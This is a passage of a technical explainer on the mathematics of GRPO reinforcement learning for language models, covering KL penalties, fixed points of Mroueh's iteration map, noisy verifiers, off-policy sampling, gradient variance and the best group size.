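The lower bounds don't depend on p_ref. If the reference gives the better answer any nonzero probability, GRPO's resting policy gives it at least 1 − β/γ or 1/(1 + β²). If the reference gives it zero probability, so does the resting policy. The resting probability therefore jumps at p_ref = 0, whereas in RLHF it falls smoothly to zero along with p_ref, as these values for β = 0.2 show.

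| p_ref | RLHF | GRPO, G = 2 | GRPO, very large G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The jump comes from the direction of the KL divergence, since the forward KL hardly depends on how rare a newly adopted answer was under the reference policy. When p_ref is close to zero, the forward KL is about −log(1 − p), so for pairs with fixed rewards, GRPO maximizes p + β log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1 − β. The reverse KL contains the term p log(p/p_ref), which grows without limit as p_ref approaches zero.

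Whether the resting probability jumps depends on β and the group size. With pairs, it jumps only if β < γ. At β = γ, it equals √p_ref, which rises steeply near zero but continuously. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of G answers, it jumps only if β < √(G−1), the slope of F at p = 0. For groups of 16, this means β below about 3.9, and in the limit of very large groups the jump occurs at every β.

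At the penalty strengths that trainers use, the difference from RLHF matters less than you might expect from the jump. With β = 0.04, RLHF also raises a one-in-a-million answer to near certainty, and it leaves an answer's probability below one half only when p_ref is below about 1.4×10⁻¹¹. Vojnovic and Yun mention that 0.04 was the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, and conclude that the reward may largely determine the resting policy at that setting.

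Sampling is the more important limit. If the starting model answers correctly one time in a million, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 answers contains a correct one, and until such a group is sampled, the reward term has nothing to reinforce. The formulas describe where training would settle if it ran long enough with exact averages, but a real run may stop long before that.

Updating the reference policy also changes the policy that GRPO settles on. Suppose each round trains until the policy settles, then uses that policy as the next reference. With β = 1 and groups of two, each round replaces the success probability with its square root, so a starting probability of 0.2 becomes 0.45, then 0.67, then 0.82. Repeating the process pushes the probability toward 1 for any β. In RLHF, n such rounds have exactly the same effect as dividing β by n.

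### Changing GRPO back into RLHF

GRPO differs from RLHF in the direction of its penalty and in dividing by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun examine the effect of removing each difference.

Multiplying the penalty by the probability ratio π/π_old restores the reverse KL. The resting policy then satisfies

$$\pi(o|q)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)\,e^{\mathcal P_G(o|\pi)/\beta},$$

which is logarithmic pooling with the expected advantage in place of the reward. It is still self-referential. For pairs without ties, the expected advantage is twice the probability of winning minus 1, so the condition matches the equilibrium of Nash learning from human feedback with half the β. For pairs with right-or-wrong rewards it is exactly the RLHF solution, because the expected advantages of a correct and a wrong answer always differ by 1. This single change is therefore enough in that case. The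 jump at zero also disappears for pairs.

Removing the division while keeping GRPO's penalty makes the expected advantage (1 − 1/G)(r − μ), where μ is the policy's average reward. The resting policy is then the maximum of a fixed objective, expected reward minus a multiple of the forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the solution for a fixed reward and penalty weight β:

$$\pi(o|q)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)\,\frac{\beta}{\lambda-r(o|q)},$$

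where λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For GRPO without the division, β in this formula becomes βG/(G−1). The paper also shows that the same policy would be optimal under RLHF if each reward r were replaced by −β log(λ − r). This transformation preserves the ranking but stretches the gaps between high rewards, so the KL direction alone changes how strongly the best answers stand out.

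Making both changes gives

$$\pi(o|q)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)\,e^{(1-1/G)\,r(o|q)/\beta},$$

which is RLHF's policy with βG/(G−1) in place of β. For pairs this doubles the penalty strength, but for groups of 16 it adds only about 7%. The table shows the effect of each change on the example with p_ref = 0.2, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, where RLHF gives 0.40.

| Version | G = 2 | Very large G |
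|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Reverse KL | 0.40 | 0.68, if training starts at the reference |
| No division | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Reverse KL and no division | 0.29 | 0.40 |

In large groups, most of the difference from RLHF at this β comes from the division.

### Stable and unstable resting points

The entry of 0.68 needs its condition because GRPO with the reverse KL, the division and very large groups can have two resting points. For right-or-wrong rewards, the slope of the objective at success probability p is

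$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}-\beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.2, the slope is zero at p ≈ 0.68 and p ≈ 0.935. Vojnovic and Yun describe both values as maximizing the objective, which is true under their definition because each is the best choice when the samples come from that same policy. However, the sign of the slope shows that small updates move the policy toward only the lower value.

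The slope is 0.61 at p = 0.5, −0.27 at p = 0.8 and 0.54 at p = 0.96. Policies at 0.5 and 0.8 therefore both move toward 0.68. A policy slightly below 0.935 also moves down toward 0.68, but one slightly above it moves up toward 1, so training would move away from 0.935 after any small disturbance.

If β is below about 0.90 in this example, the slope is positive everywhere, and training always moves toward p = 1. The reverse KL penalty can't prevent this because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the reward's slope grow like 1/√(1−p) near p = 1, while the penalty's slope grows only logarithmically. The forward KL's slope grows like 1/(1−p), fast enough to stop the policy before it reaches 1. GRPO's unusual penalty therefore limits the effect of its unusual normalization, and replacing only the penalty with the reverse KL removes that limit.

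This failure occurs only in the limit of infinite groups. With G answers per group, the reward's slope never exceeds √(G−1), so the reverse KL eventually outweighs it. For groups of 16 with β = 1, the example has a single resting point near 0.65. With β = 0.04, the resting point is so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

Under the original penalty, a policy can satisfy the stationary condition without maximizing GRPO's objective. With groups of two, β = 1 and p_ref = 0.01, the condition gives p = 0.1. But if the old policy is held fixed at 0.1, the objective is slightly higher at both 0.05 and 0.2, so 0.1 is a local minimum, and fully maximizing the objective in that round would move the policy away from it. Small updates with fresh samples still settle at 0.1, because they climb p − β KL(π_ref‖π), which has its only peak there. For rare answers and strong penalties,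 Vojnovic and Yun's condition is therefore best read as describing where small updates settle.

### Tests and extensions

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, apply a similar analysis to strategies, which they define as sets of answers that training reinforces or suppresses together. They prove that a fixed KL penalty can't guarantee variety, because the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once the reward gap between it and the next best is large enough relative to β. They prove the same for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to the KL.

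The formula from *EMA Policy Gradient* shows why for the forward KL. Since λ exceeds the highest reward, any strategy with a lower reward keeps less than β/gap of its reference probability, where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. Suppose two strategies are equally common in the reference and succeed 90% and 80% of the time, β is 0.04, groups are large, and the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. The weaker strategy then keeps a probability of 16% under the forward KL and 8% under the reverse KL. GRPO's penalty leaves the weaker strategy more probability here, but under either penalty that probability shrinks as the gap grows.

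*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports the closest experimental check of such resting points. A 9-billion-parameter model answered four-option questions with a single letter, so its policy could be read directly from its output probabilities. The options earned 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group. After 500 steps, all 12 runs for which the theory gave a formula had reached the predicted policy, with absolute errors over the four options summing to at most 0.018.

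In this setting, there is no formula for the resting point of GRPO with the division, so the researchers computed it numerically. With groups of four and eight, training ended within 0.01 of the predicted probability for each option. In simulations of the version without the division, clipping and up to eight updates per batch moved the resting points only slightly, as expected if the policy stops changing and the probability ratio stays at 1. These results support predicting GRPO's outcome from a self-referential condition. But the runs had no KL penalty, so they don't test the factor 1/(1 − x).

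## Does GRPO provably raise the probability of a correct answer?

For an idealized version of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, Mroueh proved that if training converges, the model solves each prompt more often than the reference policy does, unless the reference never or always solves it. This holds for every penalty strength β. But for some combinations of β and initial success probability, training doesn't converge, and the success probability oscillates forever.

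In the idealization described earlier, groups are infinitely large, there is no clipping, and the penalty is the true reverse KL. Each round's new policy exactly maximizes the objective and generates the samples for the next round.

### Correct answers against wrong ones

Suppose the old policy solves a prompt with probability p. The rewards then have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)), so a correct answer has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1−p)). These are 3 and −0.33 at p = 0.1, and 0.33 and −3 at p = 0.9. GRPO therefore mainly reinforces rare successes on hard prompts and mainly suppresses rare failures on easy ones.

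Correct answers make up a share p of the samples, and p√((1−p)/p) equals √(p(1−p)). Wrong answers make up a share 1−p, and their total weight has the same size. The reward term therefore becomes

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,|\,\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,|\,\text{wrong}\big]\Big),$$

where ρ is the probability ratio between the new and old policies, and both averages run over the old policy's answers. Mroueh calls this a weighted contrastive loss, meaning one that trains a model by comparing good examples with bad ones. In supervised training, people usually have to collect the examples. Here the old policy writes both kinds, and an automatic check sorts them.

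### From one round to the next

Each round maximizes the average advantage minus β KL(π‖π_ref). This is the RLHF problem with the advantage in place of the reward, so the solution has the same exponential form:

$$\pi_n(o|q)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)\,e^{A(o)/\beta}.$$

All correct answers have the same advantage, so the round multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. The same is true of wrong answers. The success probability on each prompt is therefore enough to track the whole policy.

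With the stabilizer c, the gap between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1−p)+c). Dividing the total probability of correct answers by that of wrong ones removes Z and gives the new odds of success:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+c}}\right).$$

Solving for pₙ gives Mroueh's iteration map:

$$T(p)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+c}}\right)} .$$

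The formula depends on the old policy only through its success probability, p. Each round starts again from the reference policy's odds of success and multiplies them by a factor that is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. A model that rarely succeeds therefore gets a large factor, but once it succeeds half the time, the next factor is smaller, and its success probability can fall.

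### Why success ends above the reference

The exponent in the odds formula is positive, so the exponential factor is greater than 1 and T(p) > p_ref for every p. A fixed point satisfies p* = T(p*), so p* > p_ref. At least one fixed point exists because T is a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, so its graph must cross the diagonal. The theorem needs no condition on β, which Mroueh credits Omar El Mansouri with noticing.

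The argument also shows that the probability of success exceeds p_ref after every round, not only at the end, although it can fall from one round to the next. By the formula, the odds of success after each round are at least e^(2/β) times the reference odds when c is negligible, because √(p(1−p)) is at most 1/2. RLHF with rewards of 1 and 0 multiplies the reference odds by e^(1/β), so at the same β this version of GRPO always raises the probability of success more than RLHF does.

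The theorem's conclusion also holds with finite groups and with GRPO's original penalty in place of the reverse KL. With groups of G answers, a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by F′(p) on average, where F′(p) is the slope of GRPO's transform and is also positive. With the original penalty and right-or-wrong rewards, Vojnovic and Yun's condition for a resting point becomes p(1−p)F′(p) = β(p − p_ref). The left side is positive whenever 0 < p < 1, so again p > p_ref.

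The theorem depends on treating each prompt as a separate problem. When prompts share a network's parameters, an update that helps most of them can hurt some. Mroueh also bounds the error when a network only approximates each round's optimum, but the bound requires the total error over all rounds to stay small.

If the reference model gives correct answers zero probability, the probability of success stays at 0, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. It also stays at 1 if the reference model is always correct.

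### Convergence, overshooting and oscillation

The table shows how the map behaves when applied repeatedly. It uses c = 10⁻⁵, the value in Mroueh's plots. The last column shows where training would stop if it took many small steps from the reference instead of fully maximizing the objective in each round.

| p_ref | β | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually | With small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
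| 0.2 | 1 | 0.753 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.292 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.352 | 0.002 | 0.143 | 0.002 | alternates between 0.002 and 0.059 | 0.009 |

In the top row, the success probability jumps to 0.75 after the first round and then slowly declines to 0.68, still much higher than the reference model's. With β = 5, the stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference, and the success probability settles almost immediately at 0.28. RLHF would reach only 0.23 with the same penalty.

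The third row starts with a lower success probability than the top row but ends with a higher one. With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.01, the map has fixed points at about 0.15, 0.987 and almost exactly 1. The first round overshoots the lowest fixed point and lands at 0.996, which is above 0.987, so the success probability then rises toward 1 in later rounds. With small steps, it would stop at 0.15 instead.

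For p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, the success probability has fixed points at about 0.68 and 0.935, as found earlier, and a third almost exactly at 1. The first round of training leaves it below 0.935, so it converges to about 0.68. The theorem guarantees that all three fixed points exceed p_ref, but it doesn't determine which one training reaches.

A fixed point attracts nearby values if a small deviation from it shrinks in each round, which requires the slope of T there to be between −1 and 1. When c is negligible, Mroueh's condition for this is

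$$\beta>\frac{|2p^*-1|}{2\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}} .$$

At p* = 0.68 the right side is 0.39, so β = 1 satisfies the condition. At p* = 0.935 it is about 1.76, so β = 1 fails the condition and any small deviation from that fixed point grows. Very close to 1, the stabilizer makes the boost almost constant, and the fixed point there attracts nearby values.

In the bottom row of the table, the only fixed point below one half is about 0.0086. The condition there requires β to exceed about 5.3, so it narrowly fails at β = 5. The next boost is very large when success is low and much smaller when success is higher, so success swings up and down. The swings shrink at first but never stop. Mroueh describes this case as divergent, although success stays above 0.001 in every round after the start.

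These oscillations depend on fully maximizing the objective in each round while holding the old policy's statistics fixed. An optimizer that takes small steps and collects new samples would approach 0.0086 without oscillating. The large overshoot also depends on infinitely large groups. With 16 answers per group, the boost can't exceed √15/β. For p_ref = 0.01 and β = 1, the success probability then reaches 0.30 after the first round instead of 0.996, and eventually settles near 0.13.

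### The test on GSM8K

Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The run used the GRPO implementation in the TRL library, with β = 0.1, 16 answers per group, 10 updates per batch and a sampling temperature of 0.1. After one pass through the training questions, average success on the 1,319 test questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%, measured over 50 sampled answers per question.

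This rise is in the direction the theorem predicts, but almost any working reinforcement learning algorithm should also raise average success. The theorem also applies to each prompt separately, and an average can hide prompts on which the model got worse.

The size of the rise is a better test of the theory, and the measured and predicted sizes differ widely. At β = 0.1, the theory predicts that each round multiplies the odds of success by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the reference solves a question 1% of the time, the predicted failure rate after one round is at most 0.00002%. Even a success rate of one in 100 million would rise above 80%. Taken literally, the theory predicts nearly 100% success on every question the model has any realistic chance of solving.

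The mismatch likely arose because training stopped far from the fixed point. One pass gives each training question a single round of updates, and ten clipped gradient steps can't come close to multiplying the odds of success by 485 million. The penalty's direction doesn't explain the mismatch, because with GRPO's original penalty, β = 0.1 and groups of 16, the success probability at the fixed point would still be above 94% for any prompt with a positive p_ref.

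A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same data with the same β for several passes, replacing the reference with the latest model after each pass. The success rate reached 45% to 50%, depending on the version of GRPO. Replacing the reference makes the two experiments less comparable, but the predicted limit is close to 100% in both, so the original run probably stopped at 37.5% before reaching its limit.

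The low sampling temperature also makes the theory harder to test. A temperature of 0.1 raises each token's probability to the tenth power and rescales the results. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the model then samples the more likely one 98% of the time. As a result, many groups contain nearly identical answers that are all correct or all wrong, so their advantages are zero.

Mroueh also compared the success rates of individual questions with the map's predictions. Among a few randomly chosen questions, some success rates quickly approached 1, while others went up and down. Success rates hardly changed for questions with a measured p_ref of 0. Across the test set, the average distance between measured success and the predicted fixed point fell during training and then leveled off, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors.

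These comparisons are weaker evidence than they may seem, because at β = 0.1 the predicted fixed point is almost exactly 1 for every question the reference solved at least once in 50 tries, and 0 for the others. The distance to the prediction therefore shrinks whenever success rises on questions the reference sometimes solved, whatever the reason. The map also predicts no oscillation at this β, because it takes success almost to 1 in the first round. The observed oscillations must have another cause, such as sampling error. With 50 samples, the estimate for a question with p = 0.5 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

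A measured p_ref of 0 doesn't mean the true value is 0. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, 50 samples will contain no correct answer about 60% of the time. The model also never trained on these test questions. Their success rates changed only because training on other questions generalized, and the map doesn't describe that effect.

The experiment supports the claim that GRPO with verifiable rewards can raise the success rate above the reference model's, but not the formula for the size of the increase. A stronger test would measure success on the training questions and use a larger β, so that different theories predict clearly different values. For example, with p_ref = 0.2 and β = 2, Mroueh's map converges to 0.41, while RLHF's formula gives 0.29.

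### Other normalizations and penalties

A later version of Mroueh's paper, presented at ICML 2026, compares GRPO with and without dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, and with penalties that pull the model toward the reference policy, the previous policy or both. For each combination, we can derive an explicit solution for the next policy in the same way as before.

These solutions are easiest to compare in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Let σ be the standard deviation of the old policy's rewards, and assume c is negligible. The table gives each version's formula for the next round's log-odds and shows where that version ends up, starting from p_ref = 0.2 with β = 1.

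| Advantages divided by σ? | Penalty toward | Log-odds in the next round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | reference | reference's log-odds + 1/(βσ) | 0.68 |
| no | reference | reference's log-odds + 1/β | 0.40 |
| yes | previous policy | previous log-odds + 1/(βσ) | 1 |
| no | previous policy | previous log-odds + 1/β | 1 |

Without division by the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy reaches the RLHF solution in a single round. The boost to correct answers no longer depends on the old policy, so the probability of success can't overshoot or oscillate, and it has only one fixed point.

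If the penalty is toward the previous policy, the probability of a correct answer rises every round and approaches 1 from any positive starting value. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the method is equivalent to RLHF with a reference updated every round, so n rounds have the same effect as dividing β by n. β then affects how quickly the model moves away from its starting point but not where it ends up.

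Optimization researchers call this approach policy mirror descent. According to *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026), developers have used it to train models such as Kimi K1.5 and K2. The exact update requires the normalizing constant Z, which is hard to estimate from a few samples. In practice, the average reward replaces the log Z term. The paper shows that this approximation has the same effect as adding a penalty on the χ² divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The penalty discourages large changes in probability.

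With the previous-policy penalty, dividing by σ affects only the speed of learning. For β = 10, raising the success probability from 0.01 to 0.99 takes 28 rounds with the division and 92 without it. Part of this difference comes from larger steps, since σ is at most 1/2 and dividing by it at least doubles every boost. The boost grows further when answers are mostly right or mostly wrong, because σ is smaller then. Ge, Liang and colleagues similarly interpret the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. They show that the variance of the rewards estimates the local curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the model changes.

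When both penalties are present, let β be the weight of the penalty toward the reference and κ the weight of the one toward the previous policy. With ℓ for log-odds, the next round is

$$\ell_n=\frac{\beta\,\ell_{\text{ref}}+\kappa\,\ell_{n-1}+1/\sigma_{n-1}}{\beta+\kappa}.$$

At a fixed point, ℓₙ = ℓₙ₋₁, so κ cancels out. The extra penalty therefore doesn't change the fixed points or the guarantee that they exceed p_ref. But it shortens each step, which can prevent oscillation. With p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5, setting κ = 5 gives success probabilities of 0.023, 0.0094 and 0.0086 in the first three rounds, and the probability then stays near 0.0086.

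The extra penalty can also change which fixed point training reaches. For p_ref = 0.01 and β = 1, the success probability goes to 1 without the extra penalty. With κ = 1, it settles at 0.15 because the more cautious first round reaches only 0.61. Large steps help in this case because the reward term and penalty pull toward different fixed points, and a large step can cross from one side to the other.

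### When the check makes mistakes

The theorem is about the probability of earning a reward of 1, which equals the probability of being correct only if the automatic check makes no mistakes. The ICML version of Mroueh's paper also studies how noisy feedback can harm learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out that unit tests cover only some cases and that human labels and AI judges also contain errors. They use a simplified model, in which the policy chooses among a set of options, to study whether such noise only slows learning or can reverse its outcome.

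We can include random errors in Mroueh's original map. Suppose the check accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The share of answers it accepts is m = tp + f(1−p), so the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers becomes

$$\frac{t-f}{\sqrt{m(1-m)+c}} .$$

If t > f, the gap is positive and success still ends above the reference. When p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, a check with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 lowers the limit from 0.68 to 0.51. At β = 0.1, success would still end close to 1, so this amount of noise would mainly affect how fast the model learns. If t = f, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and success stays at p_ref. If t < f, training makes the model worse. With t = 0.4, f = 0.5 and β = 0.1, success falls from 0.2 to about 0.03.

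If the check always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, GRPO can make that mistake more common even as accuracy improves. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time and makes this mistake 5% of the time. GRPO assigns both answers the same advantage, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. At β = 0.1, nearly every answer eventually passes the check, with correct answers rising to about 80% and the mistake to about 20%.

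### Training on older samples

The map holds the old policy's statistics fixed while the new policy improves. Mroueh and colleagues took this as a reason to train GRPO off-policy, that is, on answers from an earlier copy of the model. GRPO already does this when it makes several updates from one batch. In their version, the earlier copy generates new answers for every update but is refreshed only every ten updates. This saves time on large models, because copying new parameters to the machines that generate answers can be slow.

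They also prove a lower bound on the improvement from each update. Let R(π) be the expected reward on a prompt, between 0 and 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the current policy's rewards. For samples from the current policy π_k, the bound is

$$R(\pi)-R(\pi_k)\ \ge\ \frac{R(\pi)-R(\pi_k)}{\sigma}-\frac{2(1-\sigma)}{\sigma}\,\text{TV}(\pi,\pi_k),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' answer probabilities. The fraction with R is the expected advantage of the new policy, so the inequality seems to show that raising the expected advantage enough guarantees a higher reward.

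However, the right side can't be positive, apart from a tiny effect of the stabilizer. The reward can't rise by more than TV, and 2(1−σ) is at least 1 because σ is at most 1/2, so 2(1−σ) times TV is always at least as large as the rise in reward. For example, if an update moves a tenth of the total probability from wrong to correct answers, raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2, the bound gives −0.13. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that any update improves the model.

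A simpler argument does give a guarantee. The expected advantage is the change in expected reward divided by σ, so any update that makes it positive on a prompt also raises the expected reward on that prompt. If the samples come from an older copy of the policy, this argument guarantees an improvement only over that copy. For example, if the older copy succeeds 40% of the time and the current policy 45%, a new policy that succeeds 43% of the time has a positive expected advantage but is worse than the current one. The older copy therefore has to be close to the current policy, as Mroueh and colleagues also require.

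They use the bound to explain why it helps to skip groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, as the DAPO recipe does. When σ is close to zero, the factor (1−σ)/σ becomes very large and makes the bound strongly negative. In the GSM8K runs, training with standard GRPO was unstable, and success peaked at 45%. Skipping uniform groups stabilized training and raised success to 50%. Generating answers from a copy of the model up to ten updates old had the same effect. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of success ranged from 0.3 to 3 percentage points.

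Because the bound is never positive, skipping uniform groups may help for another reason. These groups contribute nothing to the reward term, but they do contribute to the KL penalty. In Mroueh and colleagues' formula, skipping a group removes both terms, so it weakens the KL penalty's restraint on prompts that the model always or never solves. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the one they propose.

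On larger models, using older samples made little difference to accuracy. Mroueh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with β = 0.001. It initially scored 29% on the 2024 AIME and 83% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test. The best checkpoints reached about 32% and 87%, with or without older samples. Selecting the best checkpoint exaggerates the gains, since the median AIME score was about 30% for both methods. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model and no KL penalty, both methods reached a training reward of about 50%, and using older samples made training about 1.35 times as fast.

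## How much of the theory survives real training?

The derivations so far assume some combination of very large groups, exact optimization, no clipping, and answers treated as single actions. In real training, most departures from these assumptions only add noise or slow learning, but a few also change the objective.

### Groups with identical rewards

With right-or-wrong rewards, a group's answers are all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, and such a group contributes nothing to the reward term.

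| Success probability | G = 4 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.0001 | 99.96% | 99.84% | 99.4% |

The same percentages apply to prompts with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.9999, where the groups are nearly always all correct.

The finite-group version of F accounts for these empty groups only on average. At p = 0.0001 with 16 answers per group, about one group in 625 contains a correct answer, and that answer gets an advantage of 3.87. The average update is a steady step uphill, but a real run gets no signal from hundreds of groups and then one large update. A run that visits the prompt ten times has a 98% chance of never sampling a correct answer.

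Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, point out that when the success rate p is small, a group of G samples contains a success with probability about Gp, so doubling that probability requires doubling the group size. They ran into this problem while training models to recover from misleading reasoning. They replaced a passage of a correct solution with a plausible but wrong one and had the model continue from there, and at first it almost never reached the right answer. They then let the model write a correction while it could see both versions of the passage, and trained it to produce that correction when it saw only the wrong one. This raises p without enlarging the group, so GRPO has successes to reinforce.

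### Groups with a single success

A group with one correct answer does give an update, but a noisy one. Let k be the number of correct answers in the group. Li and colleagues show that, without clipping, the reward term's gradient is then a multiple of the difference between two averages of ∇log π, one over the correct answers and one over the wrong ones. Its squared signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR}^2(k)=\frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2}{V_1/k+V_0/(G-k)},$$

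where μ₁ and μ₀ are the true averages for correct and wrong answers, and V₁ and V₀ measure how much individual answers vary around them. With k = 1, the term V₁ is not divided by anything, because a single answer has to represent all correct ones. The gradient then reinforces that answer's accidental features together with whatever made it correct.

If V₁ and V₀ are equal, the ratio peaks when half the answers are correct, because each additional success also removes a failure from the group. In a group of 16, the ratio at this peak is about twice as high as with one success. The paper describes the ratio as increasing with k, but in this case it falls once more than half the answers are correct.

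Dividing by the standard deviation scales signal and noise equally, so their ratio stays the same, but it changes how much each group counts in the batch. It multiplies the update by 4.1 for a group of 16 with one success and by 2 for a group with eight, so the noisiest groups are scaled up the most. Li and colleagues add that clipping and the KL penalty can't remove this noise, because neither supplies more correct answers.

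### The gradient as an average over pairs

A more general account of the noise comes from *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, which shows that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic. A U-statistic is the average of a symmetric function over all pairs (or triples, and so on) in a sample. The ordinary sample variance is an example, since it equals the average of (x_i − x_j)²/2 over all pairs. For GRPO without the division, the gradient for one prompt is

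$$\hat g=\binom G2^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(o_i|q)-\nabla\log\pi(o_j|q)\big).$$

This version compares each answer with the mean of the others. Using the mean of the whole group, as GRPO does, only multiplies the result by (G−1)/G.

Each pair of answers with different rewards pushes the model toward the better answer and away from the worse one. Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing. In a group of 16 answers with one success, 15 of the 120 pairs contribute, and all of them contain the same correct answer. With eight successes, 64 pairs contribute, and they include eight different correct answers.

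The statistician Wassily Hoeffding worked out the errors of such averages in 1948. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, apply his decomposition to get an exact formula for the mean squared error of the gradient when a batch contains B prompts with G answers each:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)} .$$

The first term exists because different prompts call for different changes to the model and a batch contains only some of the prompts. The second is the noise from sampling answers, which would remain even if the trainer knew the model's true average reward on each prompt. The third is the extra error from estimating that average from the group. PPO's second network estimates the same average, so c₃ measures how much GRPO loses compared with using a perfect second network.

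The third term adds little to the second except in very small groups. Gong and colleagues measured c₃/c₂ on five training sets and found values between 0.91 and 1.01, so the third term is about 1/(G−1) times the second. It adds about 100% to the second term in groups of two, but only 14% in groups of eight and 1.6% in groups of 64.

An earlier experiment in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* fits these figures. It used 500 arithmetic questions and three versions of a half-billion-parameter model: base, instruction-tuned, and instruction-tuned with worked examples in the prompt. For each version, the paper compared the gradient errors of GRPO, REINFORCE, which subtracts no average, and an ideal method that knows the true average reward. REINFORCE had the largest error at every group size. GRPO's error was close to the ideal method's at eight answers per group and nearly indistinguishable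 from it at 32 and 64.

The paper also proves that in large groups GRPO's error is the lowest possible for any method that subtracts from the reward a number that depends only on the prompt. The proof assumes that the squared length of ∇log π is uncorrelated with the reward. That assumption would fail if, for example, wrong answers were longer and had larger gradients. Subtracting a different number would then reduce the error further.

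When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the gradient is no longer exactly a U-statistic, because each pair's term then depends on the whole group. The gradient approaches a U-statistic as the group size G grows, provided that the true standard deviation of the rewards stays away from zero. This condition excludes prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, where finite groups cause the most problems.

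### The best group size

Generating answers takes most of the computing time, so a trainer usually has a fixed number N = BG of answers to spend on each update. Larger groups then mean fewer prompts. The error becomes

$$\frac1N\left(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\right),\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

N doesn't appear in the formula for G*, so a trainer who has the compute to generate more answers should add prompts and keep the group size the same. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* calls this a universal scaling law, though its version of the formula omits the 1. The table shows the ratios that Gong and colleagues estimated after 150 training steps and the group sizes those ratios imply.

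| Training set | c₃/c₁ | Implied best group size |
|---|---|---|
| Converting numbers between bases | 7.0 | 4 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 |
| Prime factorization | 41 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 24 |

To save computation, the researchers estimated these ratios from the last four of the network's 28 layers, so the ratios for the full model may differ.

The wrong group size can raise the error slightly or severalfold. On GSM8K, the formula gives an error 4% above the minimum for groups of eight, 10% above it for groups of 64, and 73% above it for groups of two. On base conversion, groups of 64 would have about five times the minimum error, because each batch would contain too few prompts to represent the task well.

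Training experiments agree with the GSM8K figures but show little beyond that. The earlier paper trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 answers per update and group sizes from 4 to 128. Groups of 32 did best at four of the five checkpoints, with groups of 16 close behind at two of them. Over five runs, however, most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant, as expected from such a flat minimum.

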